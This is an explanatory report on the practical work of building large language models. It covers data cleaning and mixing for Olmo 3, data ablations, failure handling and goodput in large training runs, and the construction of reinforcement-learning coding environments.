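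Briefly's *I work at Meta's Superintelligence Labs and used to be at OpenAI* summarises a Business Insider account by a researcher who moved from OpenAI to the group that develops Meta's most advanced models. The researcher describes finding a weakness in the current version of a model and trying to fix it before a deadline. If the fix is late, the next version may no longer have the same weakness. A task that looks like a day's work can take a week because so much about it is unknown.

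The researcher also explains that a lab can't simply hire more people, because everyone needs compute to do anything useful and a larger team has to share the same supply. This is another possible explanation for the low share of research among OpenAI's vacancies. A lab with plenty of research left to do may still hire few researchers because it has no processors for them to use. A shortage of compute would also make choosing experiments a larger part of the job.

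Personal accounts like these explain why the work is done the way it is, which a list of duties cannot. But only a few people write them, and they may not be typical. Former employees can be more candid, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly. French-Owen, for example, left about a year before OpenAI's agents began working more hours than its researchers. Current employees know more about present conditions but have stronger reasons to avoid confidential details or criticism of their employer. People also tend to remember a launch or a crisis better than an ordinary week of checking data, so their accounts may give too much space to the dramatic parts of the job.

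Advertisements, credits and staff accounts all largely leave out contractors. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a partial exception, with 27 open human-data roles in March 2026. Denain and Hutcheson found no dedicated labelling jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but they note that labs other than xAI also use human labelling at scale and tend to outsource it or hire less visibly. OpenAI's October list includes a finance job buying professional services for human data, but the people who write the examples and ratings may work for another company and appear in none of these records.

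## What does data work involve, and how large a part is it?

Pre-training data work turns raw web pages, PDFs and code into the tokens a model learns from. Olmo 3 is again a good example, because its developers recorded how much text they removed at each step and tested many of their choices.

### Collecting sources and extracting text

Most of Olmo 3's text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 releases of the archive, covering mid-2013 to late 2024 and containing 252.6 billion documents. They also ran their own crawler, mainly on academic sites, and collected 238 million PDFs without bypassing paywalls. They included only large sources in pre-training, because a small one has little effect among trillions of tokens, and saved small but valuable sources for midtraining.

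Licences caused extra work. Some of the best synthetic mathematics and code data came from Meta's Llama models, whose licence would have required any model trained on that data to have "Llama" in its name. The team therefore made its own versions of several datasets with Qwen models, which have more permissive terms.

Extraction separates a page's text from its code and layout. It often leaves behind menus and phrases such as "items in cart", which later filters have to remove. It can also ruin mathematical notation, so for mathematical web pages the team switched to FineMath, a dataset whose makers had reprocessed the pages to preserve the notation. For PDFs, the team used its own text-recognition tool, with a simpler program as a fallback. The team discarded any document that needed the fallback for more than one page in 250, since frequent failures were a sign of unreliable text.

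### Filtering by rules and removing duplicates

The next steps removed about 96% of the web documents.

| After this step | Web documents left | Removed in this step |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion | |
| Filtering by rules | 38.7 billion | 85% |
| Removing exact duplicates | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 9.8 billion | 23% |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 1% |

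The rules are simple. Limits on length removed about 40% of the original documents, and limits on symbols removed another 22%. Other rules removed spam, repetitive pages and non-English text. A bad rule can remove useful text without causing an error message, so engineers have to train small models on the filtered data to check for this. Ettinger and colleagues tested a set of rules borrowed from another dataset and kept only the two that improved the data.

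Exact duplicates are easy to find because identical texts produce identical fingerprints. Near-duplicates, such as one article on two sites with different headers, are harder. Engineers break each document into short overlapping sequences of tokens and calculate

similarity = sequences in both documents ÷ sequences in either document

Suppose two articles have 100 distinct sequences each and share 90 of them. Together they have 110, so their similarity is 90 ÷ 110, or 0.82. The Olmo 3 team aimed to remove documents with a similarity of 0.8 or more.

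Comparing every pair of 12.8 billion documents would take about 80 quintillion comparisons, so the team used MinHash, which quickly groups documents that are probably similar. The team then checked the similarities within each group to catch false matches. It also split the documents into 32 parts and processed each separately, so two near-copies in different parts could both remain in the dataset.

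The last step removed long passages that appeared repeatedly, such as standard page footers. It deleted few whole documents but 14% of the text. Cutting only the repeated passages would have left short, meaningless fragments between them, so the team wrote a method that removed those fragments too.

PDFs needed a further check for personal information. A name next to an employer is normal in a conference paper but not in a bank statement, so a filter that looks only for names and employers makes mistakes. People annotated examples to work out which types of document were meant for the public. Two language models then applied the resulting rules and removed 4.9% of the remaining PDFs.

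The effects of these steps can add up. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset from the same institute, reports that quality filtering improved a 1.2-billion-parameter model, adding content filtering improved it further, and removing duplicate paragraphs improved it again.

### Filtering by trained classifiers

Rules can detect a page full of symbols but not one that is dull or explains its subject badly. The Olmo 3 team trained two small classifiers, one to sort documents into 24 topics and the other to score their quality. They divided each topic into 20 quality levels, which gave them 480 groups that they could include in the training data in different amounts.

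Both classifiers make mistakes. About 76% of the topic classifier's labels were correct on 20,000 test documents. The quality classifier learned from examples of good text that were largely explanations, instructions and chatbot conversations, so it measures how closely a document resembles that kind of writing, and a good short story might score poorly.

Developers commonly use quality scores to keep everything above a cut-off. Ettinger and colleagues instead discarded the worst 40% of each topic and repeated the best documents up to seven times. They compared the two approaches by training models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The table shows the results in bits per byte, where lower is better.

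| Data used | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 30% | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Best 5% | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Olmo 3's graded repetition | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Training on only the best 5% of the data meant repeating it about 11 times, and the resulting model did worse on question answering and code than one trained on the best 30%. Stricter filtering can therefore produce a worse model, even if the remaining documents are better.

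### Rewriting and generating text

Developers increasingly use language models to rewrite documents, for example as clearer explanations or sets of questions and answers. For midtraining, the Olmo 3 team used a Qwen model to rewrite 9.6 billion tokens of mathematical web pages into 5.6 billion. In short tests, the rewritten text raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 6.3 points per billion tokens, compared with 2.2 for the original pages. The comparison somewhat favours the rewritten text because its test used fewer tokens, and gains per token shrink as a model sees more of the same material.

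Generating text also takes compute, but a large model may not be necessary. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that a rewriting model with 1.7 billion parameters gave better results than an earlier method that used one with 70 billion, at up to 30 times lower cost.

The quality of the rewriter does not necessarily limit the new model. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports that a 22-billion-parameter model trained partly on rewritten text predicted several kinds of web text better than its rewriter did, with a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. The experiment counted the compute used for rewriting as part of its budget. The researchers had forecast the model's final loss (its average prediction error) to within 1.1%, using much smaller experiments.

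Models can deteriorate if they train only on other models' output, a problem called model collapse. Developers usually avoid this by mixing synthetic text with original documents. Another danger is synthetic data that resembles a particular test too closely. The Olmo 3 team generated 100 variations on each of 7,500 practice problems from MATH, a difficult mathematics test. A short training run on this data raised the MATH score by 13 points but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by about two points. The team noticed the drop because it checked MMLU after each mathematics experiment.

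### Setting the mixture

After cleaning its data, the Olmo 3 team had 9.31 trillion tokens to choose from and planned to train on about 6 trillion. The table shows what it chose.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the final mixture | Share of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
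| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers from arXiv | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

Code appears about three times on average in the mixture, and mathematical web pages appear more than four times. The mixture includes 3.15 billion of the 9.67 billion available web documents, leaving out about two-thirds. The token counts make this cut look smaller because the mixture repeats the best web documents.

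To find good proportions, the team trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens of a different mixture. Its rule of thumb was five models per category, or about 120 for the 24 web topics. It then fitted a formula that predicted test results from the proportions and searched for the mixture with the best predicted results, limiting how often any source could repeat.

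The resulting web mixture contained much more science and software text than the web naturally does. In a test with one-billion-parameter models, it improved bits per byte by an average of 0.056 over the natural proportions. Performance got worse on 13 of the 54 tasks, but by no more than 0.035 on any of them.

The data sources kept changing during this work, and the PDFs were ready much later than the rest. Repeating every experiment would have been expensive, so the team kept the mixture it had already found fixed, as a single source, and worked out only how to combine it with the new material.

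### Removing test questions and tokenizing

Questions from public tests often end up in training data, which can make a model look better than it is. The Olmo 3 team wrote a tool that takes samples of each midtraining document and looks for matching text in the tests. When it finds a match, it checks the surrounding words and removes the document if enough of them also match. The team set the threshold after reading many examples.

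The first version missed questions from SQuAD, a reading test, because of a fault in preparing the text. It also mishandled DROP, another reading test, because DROP asks short questions about long passages. After fixing these problems, the team found whole test sets in existing public datasets and removed more than 60,000 DROP training examples.

To measure the effect, the team trained on both the cleaned and uncleaned data. DROP scores fell considerably after cleaning, but GSM8K scores rose, even though the entire GSM8K test had leaked. The leaked questions were in a different format from the one used in testing, which may explain why they hadn't helped. The team cleaned only the data for midtraining and long documents, because models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Some test questions may therefore remain in the main pre-training data.

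The final step is to split the text into tokens, using a tokenizer with a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary suits a language poorly, the tokenizer splits that language's words into more tokens, and the same text takes more computation to process. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to how the company trained its small model SmolLM3, recommends measuring tokens per word. Qwen3's tokenizer uses 1.54 for English and 2.26 for Arabic. The tokenizer also affects arithmetic, which a model learns more easily when each digit is a separate token. Olmo 3 required little tokenizer work because it reused Olmo 2's tokenizer.

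### How a data ablation works

In a data ablation, researchers train the same small model on different data and compare the results. In Hugging Face's standard test, training a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens took about a day and a half on eight GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new filter improves its web text. It trains three models on the old data and three on the new, changing only the random starting conditions within each group. The old data gives test scores of 41.0, 41.3 and 41.6, and the new data gives 42.1, 42.4 and 42.7. The averages are 41.3 and 42.4, a difference of 1.1 points. Scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the uncertainty in the difference is

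standard error = √(0.3² ÷ 3 + 0.3² ÷ 3) = 0.24

The improvement is more than four times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If it had been only 0.3 points, the team would have needed more runs or a better test. The six runs would take about 1,700 GPU-hours, so teams often do fewer.

Larger runs are also noisy. The Olmo 3 team midtrained its 32-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, in a different order each time, and the two mathematics scores differed by 1.3 points.

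For midtraining, the team used a kind of ablation that needed less compute. It continued training a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens from a new source and 5 billion of web text, then compared the result with a model that had received only web text. For mathematics alone, it tested 25 sources in 80 such runs and kept five of the sources. With that many comparisons, some sources will look useful by luck. At a 5% false-positive rate, 80 tests of worthless data would produce about four apparent successes.

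Promising sources therefore had to pass a second test as part of a full 100-billion-token mixture. The team ran these tests in five main rounds and published scores for three.

| Candidate mixture | Average score | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 23.4 |
| Round 3 | 50.7 | 48.7 | 24.4 |
| Round 5 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 27.7 |

The 1.3-point gain in mathematics between rounds 1 and 3 is no larger than the difference between the two runs on identical data, so it is weak evidence by itself. The 8.4-point gain by round 5 is much more convincing, and it may be an underestimate because test questions had been removed only from the round 5 data.

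Raising a model's score in one subject can also lower its score in another. A mixture with extra mathematics, code and reasoning data scored 60.8 in mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mixture, but fell from 77.4 to 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science. Someone had to judge which abilities mattered more, because that could not be determined by ablation.

Ablations also reveal mistakes in formatting. When the team included the special markers that chat models use to separate turns in a conversation, the GSM8K score fell from 49 to zero. The model had started putting the markers in its answers, which made the answers unreadable to the evaluation software. When the team used ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.

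Expert intuition is a poor substitute for these tests. Hugging Face points out that training on scientific papers from arXiv can make a small model worse, probably because their style is narrow. A lower training loss doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model, either. A model trained on Wikipedia has a lower loss than one trained on general web pages because Wikipedia is easier to predict.

It is less certain that the dataset that works best for a small model will also work best for a large one. To test this for *DataDecide* (2025), researchers trained models of several sizes on many datasets and checked how often the small models' results correctly predicted which dataset was better at one billion parameters, which is still far smaller than a frontier model. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can safely be ruled out, but one that helps needs more testing closer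 to the final size.

### What developers of larger models disclose

Developers of larger models usually publish totals and broad categories, but fewer of the experiments behind them. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face. Moonshot ran some of its ablations on a 3-billion-parameter model.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a mixture of 20 trillion. An outside company, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, 1 trillion in various languages and 800 billion of code. The mixture changed twice during training.

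Other developers build on public datasets. About 70% of the data for Motif 3, a model designed partly for Korean, came from Nvidia's Nemotron collection, according to *Motif 3* (2026). The developers adjusted the data mixture continuously during training. They used 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same data would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers they tested, so token totals in different reports aren't directly comparable.

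SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a data total of 8.2 trillion tokens and lists the main changes since the company's previous model, including much more data on software engineering and tool use. It refers readers to the previous model's report for most of the data pipeline. SK Telecom masks personal information in the data it collects itself but relies on the publishers of public datasets to have done the same.

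Some descriptions of the data are much shorter. The coding company Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the lengths of the training sequences and the type of chip, but describes the data as a "large code-dominated data mix". Anthropic describes the data for Claude Mythos 5 as public, private and synthetic, which would fit almost any of these models.

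### How much of the work is data work?

Olmo 3's credits are the most detailed evidence of human effort. Of its 67 authors, 19 (28%) had a main role in collecting or preparing data for the base model. Adding those who worked on data for midtraining and post-training brings the total to 40 (60%). Fourteen worked on the base model's architecture, infrastructure and training methods, and eight of those 14 also worked on its data. Like the GPT-4V credits, these don't list hours.

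The report's page counts also suggest that data work is a large part of development. About 17 pages cover pre-training and midtraining, nearly all of them about data, while roughly one page of text covers the architecture and training software. However, the architecture had changed little since Olmo 2, so there was less to explain.

Hugging Face calls data curation "by far the most influential aspect" of training a language model. It also estimates that two or three people could now pre-train a model like Llama 3. Both can be true because a small team can reuse data that others have prepared. SmolLM3 mostly used existing datasets, some of which Hugging Face had built in earlier projects. Similarly, the people who produced Nemotron or DatologyAI's synthetic text aren't counted among the staff of the companies that train on it. A frontier lab that wants better data than its competitors probably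 has to do more of this work itself or pay for it.

Data work's share of a project is very different when measured in compute. Filtering Olmo 3's web pages by rules cost about $11,300, or 0.4% of the estimated $2.75 million for training the model. Designing and testing the filters presumably took a far larger share of the team's attention. Rewriting trillions of tokens with a language model is more expensive, and so are experiments. SmolLM3's ablations used 115,200 GPU-hours, 26% of the project's total, but they also tested architecture and training settings, not only data.

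There is less evidence from frontier labs. Neither their job advertisements nor the published breakdown of OpenAI's agent tokens lets us estimate how much staff time these labs spend on data work.

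## What does it take to keep a large training run going?

When the data is ready, engineers have to keep one program running on thousands of chips for weeks. Chips fail, networks stall, and bugs appear that smaller experiments didn't reveal.

### Why developers split a model across chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip. The biggest model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, while each of Meta's GPUs had 80 gigabytes of memory. The optimizer, the software that works out how to change each parameter, uses six times as much memory as the parameters, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

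One chip would also be far too slow. Training the model took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meta reached 400 trillion operations a second on each GPU, and at that speed a single GPU would need about 3,000 years.

Developers usually combine several ways of dividing the work.

| Method | What each GPU or group of GPUs receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Different training examples | Combining the results after every step |
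| Tensor parallelism | A slice of the calculations within each layer | Constant communication |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the model's layers | Keeping every stage busy |
| Context parallelism | Part of a long text | Sharing information between the parts |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the "experts", sections of a model that process only certain tokens | Moving tokens to the right GPU |

In a lecture, Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US research centre, advises engineers to start with data parallelism, which needs no changes to the model, then add tensor parallelism and finally pipeline parallelism.

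Llama 3 used the first three methods for most of its training on 16,384 GPUs. Eight GPUs in one server shared the calculations within each layer, and 16 such servers held successive groups of layers. These 128 GPUs together held one full copy of the model, and the run used 128 such sets, each processing different data. After every training step, all the sets combined their results to update the model. Every GPU therefore had to wait for the slowest one, and a single failure could stop the whole run.

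### How often runs fail

In 2022, Meta published an unusually frank record of these problems from training OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3, on 992 GPUs over roughly two months. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and that the team replaced over 100 machines. Meta also released its on-call engineers' 114-page logbook. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates from the amount of computing and the length of the run that the model was training only 52% to 59% of the time.

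Llama 3 used about 16 times as many GPUs. In 54 days, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, as well as 47 planned ones. GPU faults caused 268 of the 419, and software bugs caused 54. The average time between unexpected interruptions was

54 × 24 hours ÷ 419 = 3.1 hours

and the amount of computing between them was

3.1 hours × 16,384 GPUs ≈ 50,700 GPU-hours

A benchmark task that uses 8 GPUs for 8 hours takes 64 GPU-hours. At Llama 3's rate, an agent would encounter such a fault about once in 790 attempts. This assumes that Meta used all 16,384 GPUs for the whole period. If it sometimes used fewer, the rate per GPU-hour was higher.

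The failure rate does not rise in exact proportion to chip count. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for Meta's jobs on 1,024 GPUs. If the rate had grown in proportion, a job on 16,384 GPUs would have failed about every half hour.

More recent runs also differ widely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company Reflection restarted the pre-training run for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, 103 times. ByteDance has published figures for two runs on 9,600 GPUs, one for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and one for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them.

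| Pre-training run | GPUs | Failures counted | Time between failures | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | About 105 in two months | 14 hours | 13,600 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours | 50,700 |
| ByteDance, dense | 9,600 | 155 in three months | 14 hours | 134,000 |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 | 94 in one month | 7.7 hours | 73,500 |
| Beam | 6,144 | 103 in 20 days | 4.7 hours | 28,900 |

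The teams counted failures differently, so small differences in the table mean little. The two ByteDance runs are easier to compare, and the second failed nearly twice as often on the same number of GPUs. Mixture-of-experts models need more custom code, which Wan and colleagues consider a source of extra failures. New hardware can also be less reliable, as *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes about a model trained on a newly opened cluster. At the rates in the table, the 64-GPU-hour task would have a fault once in every 210 to 2,100 attempts.

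### Crashes

During Beam's pre-training, two engineers were on call at all times. Shifts changed every 24 hours with a handover meeting. The engineers recorded each failure and its fix in a shared logbook. Software restarted the run where it could and alerted the engineers if that took too long. At one failure every 4.7 hours, a typical shift would have included about five.

Crashes are the easiest failures to notice because the program stops and usually leaves an error message. ByteDance's management system, ByteRobust, also checks GPUs every 10 seconds and network equipment every 30. Without these checks, a dead network card could go unnoticed until a timeout about ten minutes later.

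The error message doesn't always identify the cause. In one month, ByteDance's largest jobs had 62 failures in which a program tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to use. Faulty infrastructure caused 21 of them. The other 41 came from mistakes in the training code, which replacing a machine wouldn't fix.

ByteRobust tries several remedies in turn. If a check finds a bad machine, the system replaces it and restarts the run. If the tests find nothing, it restarts on the same machines, since the fault may have been temporary. If the run crashes again, it undoes recent code changes. Across 19 large runs, removing a machine after a real-time check resolved 33% of failures, restarting on the same machines resolved 23%, and undoing code changes resolved 9%.

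A restarted run begins from its last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a crash wastes 15 minutes of training on average. At Llama 3's failure rate, that alone would waste about 8% of the run. Saving more often reduces the wasted time, but a full checkpoint of Beam took up 7.7 terabytes, and writing that much data can delay training. Reflection and ByteDance both copy the data in the background while training continues. ByteDance can save after every step and slow training by less than 1%.

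Restarting also takes time. Beam typically needed 9.7 minutes to complete its first new step and about 50 more to get back to 95% of full speed. In 19 cases, it crashed again before it was back up to speed.

Spare machines shorten the wait. ByteDance uses past failure rates to estimate how many machines might fail at once, and it keeps four spares for a run on 1,024 machines. Google avoids most of the wait by continuing to train on the remaining chips. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), hardware failures interrupted that model's training several times an hour. Training continued at about 97% of full speed until the failed group of chips recovered. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with at least ten minutes under the old system.

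### Hangs and slow machines

In a hang, the program stops making progress but doesn't report an error. One GPU may be waiting for data that will never arrive, and soon the others are waiting too. Standard communication software can take 30 or 60 minutes to time out. ByteRobust checks for earlier signs, such as ten minutes without traffic between machines.

To find the cause, engineers can compare stack traces, which list the functions each process is in the middle of running. Healthy machines usually have identical traces, so a machine whose trace differs may be faulty. In an example from Wan and colleagues, 12 of 16 machines had finished their calculations and were waiting to combine the results. The other four had stopped earlier. They held successive parts of the model, so a fault in any one could have blocked the rest. ByteRobust removed all four and restarted the run.

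This method also removes healthy machines. On a 9,600-GPU run, ByteDance removes eight machines at a time, although usually only one or two are faulty. The company accepts this because a longer search would leave thousands of other GPUs idle. After one hang, engineers needed several days of tests to find that two of the six machines they had removed had defective processors.

A slow machine can be just as hard to find, because every GPU waits for it and the whole cluster seems to slow down at once. ByteRobust compares stack traces every ten seconds for five rounds and removes the group that differs most often. Meta's engineers instead ranked suspicious communications between GPUs and could usually find the slow machine by investigating the first few.

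Llama 3's training speed varied by a harmless 1% to 2% over the day because the GPUs ran hotter around noon. On a ByteDance run, a diagnostic tool itself caused a slowdown by cancelling a setting that controlled the GPUs' clock speed.

Software can also slow a run down. When Hugging Face started training SmolLM3 on 384 GPUs, the speed fell sharply within hours. The shared storage was nearly full and had begun moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset elsewhere. The team copied the data onto every machine, but sharp drops in speed continued. Engineers then reproduced the drops on any single machine they tried, which ruled out a hardware fault. The drops were worse when the planned run was longer. The program that loaded the data was building an index that grew with the number of training steps, and the team's earlier experiments had been too short to reveal the problem. Replacing that program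 restored the speed.

### Silent arithmetic errors

Some faulty chips give wrong answers without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. GPUs combine their results after every step, so one wrong number can affect the whole model. The first sign may be a strange jump in the loss or a "NaN" (not a number), the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. Bad data and software bugs can cause the same symptoms.

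Engineers can check for corruption by repeating a calculation, if the software always gives exactly the same answer on healthy chips. During Gemini 2.5's training, Google's software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements, about 0.25% of all steps. Only 6% of these repeats revealed real corruption, or about one training step in 6,700. A false alarm only required repeating one step, and Google could identify a faulty chip within minutes, which could take many hours on earlier large runs.

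ByteDance uses a form of group testing when its standard checks don't find the faulty machine. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, gives wrong answers. Engineers divide the machines into six groups of four and repeat the training calculation in each group. The group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15 gives a wrong answer. They then rearrange the machines into six new groups, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups, so the engineers remove it.

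The method works only if the fault reappears during the tests, and it can single out one machine only if no other is faulty, which ByteDance has found is usually the case. The company needed it for 1.2% of failures in its 19 large runs. But such problems take disproportionately long to resolve. ByteDance took an average of 71 minutes to resolve a NaN, compared with about a minute and a half for the most common GPU error.

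### Sudden rises in the loss

The loss normally falls quickly at first and then more slowly. After a sudden rise, the loss may recover within a few steps, or the model may keep getting worse. Beam's monitoring system sent an alert when the loss moved far from its recent average.

One remedy for a sudden rise in loss is to skip some of the training data. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) recounts that the loss of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, rose suddenly on about twenty occasions. Each time, Google's engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint and skipped some of the data that followed.

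The OPT-175B team usually changed a setting instead. It lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, choosing one after which the activations in the model's final layer had started to shrink. Early in the run, it also lowered the limit on the size of the training updates. The team tried a simpler optimizer too, but the model soon stopped improving, so they switched back. They had no established remedy, so they were in effect experimenting on their main run.

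Such interventions aren't always necessary. Meta saw few spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to correct one. A stable recipe can therefore save the on-call engineer much of this work.

SmolLM3's loss became noisier after Hugging Face replaced its data-loading program. The new program read long documents in order, so one poor-quality code file could fill a whole batch (the group of examples used in one step). The team solved this by shuffling the data before training.

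### A bug that the loss didn't reveal

SmolLM3 then trained smoothly for two days, reaching about 1 trillion of its planned 11 trillion tokens. The loss looked normal, but in tests of the checkpoints, SmolLM3 did worse than its predecessor had at the same point in training. SmolLM3 had better data and 3 billion parameters, compared with the predecessor's 1.7 billion.

The SmolLM3 team had already tested its changes to the architecture and data, so it looked for differences in the training software. SmolLM3 was too large for one GPU, so it needed tensor parallelism, which splits a model across several GPUs. The earlier model had not needed it. Engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without tensor parallelism, and the version with it did worse. The software had used the same random seed for every slice of the model, so the slices started with similar values instead of unrelated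 ones.

The team found the fix, which took only a few lines of code, within a day of noticing the poor results. By then the run had used about 18,000 GPU-hours, and the team had to start it again. Continuing would probably have produced a model no better than its predecessor at almost twice the cost. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, describes a bug in the same part of OPT-175B's software that wasted some of that project's early experiments.

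These bugs are especially hard to catch because small experiments may not use the faulty code. Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter experiments did use it, but their results seemed reasonable. The comparison with old checkpoints revealed the problem, so saving and testing checkpoints was part of debugging as well as evaluation.

### How much time failures cost

Engineers measure the effect of these problems with goodput, the share of a run's time that contributes to useful progress. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports goodput of 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on a larger system. Google had raised the Gemini 1.0 figure from 85%, according to *Gemini* (2023). Meta reports over 90% for Llama 3, and ByteDance reports up to 97%. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) reports 98.48% availability for a 30-day run on tens of thousands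 of chips.

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. Gemini 2.5's chips were computing 93.4% of the time, but about 4.5% of the steps were repeats or later discarded during debugging. Excluding these steps would give about 89%.

Reflection uses this stricter kind of measure for Beam, which achieved 77% over its whole pre-training run. For 1.7 days of the lost time, the company was using the cluster for other purposes. The rest came to about 490,000 GPU-hours, more than a third of what Olmo 3 used in total.

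Reflection relaunched the run for the last fifth of the training steps with several fixes, including better fault detection and a different checkpoint schedule. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, so the cluster spent about 26% more time on useful work each day. The later period lasted only 3.4 days, so luck may explain part of the gain. *HLAT* (2024) reports a similar improvement on Amazon's chips, from 78% in a test run without automatic recovery to 99% with it.

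Automation also reduces the attention that each failure needs. People restarted OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times, whereas only three of Llama 3's interruptions required significant manual work. But somebody has to build and maintain the automation, such as ByteRobust, which contains about 40,000 lines of code. The number of failures is a poor guide to staff time, because most may need no human attention while one unusual hang can occupy several engineers for days.

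### Scheduling, tuning and serving

Much of the work takes place when nothing has failed. Before launching Beam, a designated engineer collected the changes each team wanted and froze the code. The engineer then tested the final version on fewer machines and compared its loss, speed and memory use with the expected values. Repaired machines had to pass a test of more than two hours before returning to the cluster.

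Scheduling software decides which jobs get which chips. Reflection's scheduler ranks every job and can pause or move less important ones. It gives large runs the 16 best machines in each rack of 18. The other two do lower-priority work until a large run needs them as replacements. Large jobs are harder to place because they need many suitable chips at once. On Google's older TPUs, a 128-chip job had to wait for 128 idle chips next to each other. Google's newer systems can combine groups of chips from different places, which makes it easier to work around a broken machine.

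Engineers also spend a lot of effort speeding up training on chips that are working properly. Llama 3's training used about 40% of its GPUs' maximum computing speed, and Beam's used 21% at its steady rate. The models and chips were very different, so the gap doesn't mean that Meta's engineers were better. On Beam, one small routine occupied parts of the GPU that the communication software needed, and replacing it made each training step 10% shorter.

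Adding machines can reveal new inefficiencies. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, slowed by 22%, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, when its developers went from 16 machines to 60. They had to adjust how they divided the model to recover the lost speed. Separately, correcting a mismatch between two number formats made training 13.7% faster.

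ByteDance continued this tuning during its two long runs. By the end, it was using its chips 1.25 times as efficiently as at the start in one run and 1.58 times in the other. Installing new code normally means stopping the run, so the company holds less urgent changes until the next failure, or for about a day if nothing fails.

Serving, or inference, needs similar care. It is part of training in reinforcement learning (RL) because the model has to produce many attempts at each task. Beam's main RL run used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, with roughly four or five GPUs producing attempts for every one that updated the model. After each update, the serving machines copied the new parameters and checked them before continuing.

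Serving failures are easier to contain than failures in the training program. If a machine breaks, the scheduler can restart its part of the service elsewhere while training continues. The system then repeats any interrupted attempts from the beginning. Software resolved 89 of the 99 failures that Reflection recorded during the run. Engineers still sometimes had to stop a server that kept crashing, or mark a machine as faulty when the software had not.

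## What goes into reinforcement learning environments, graders and human data?

Beam's main RL run produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Reflection gathered several million tasks for this run from public collections, outside suppliers and its own software, then kept nearly one million, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. A mistake in a task's software or grader can train the model to do the wrong thing.

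### Building one environment

Suppose an open-source billing program used to split a $10.00 bill between three customers by charging each of them $3.33, which left one cent unbilled. A programmer fixed this bug two years ago and added a test for it. An engineer at an AI lab can turn the fix into a training task by restoring the older code and asking a model to repair it.

*SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of real code changes produce useful tasks that software can check. Its system runs the tests before and after each change, and keeps the change only if the test results improve and nothing that worked before has stopped working.

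The engineer then packages the billing program with an operating system, the right version of Python and every library it needs. The usual package is a container, which runs the same way on different machines. This step often fails because old programs may need libraries that are hard to find or install. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, reports that automated attempts to build such environments succeeded 16.5% of the time, and that better tools raised this to 57.2%. Liang and colleagues save some of this work by using one environment for several changes made to a repository at around the same time.

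The task also needs hidden tests, which the model can't see while it works. Some must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, to confirm that they detect the bug. Others must pass on both, to confirm that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

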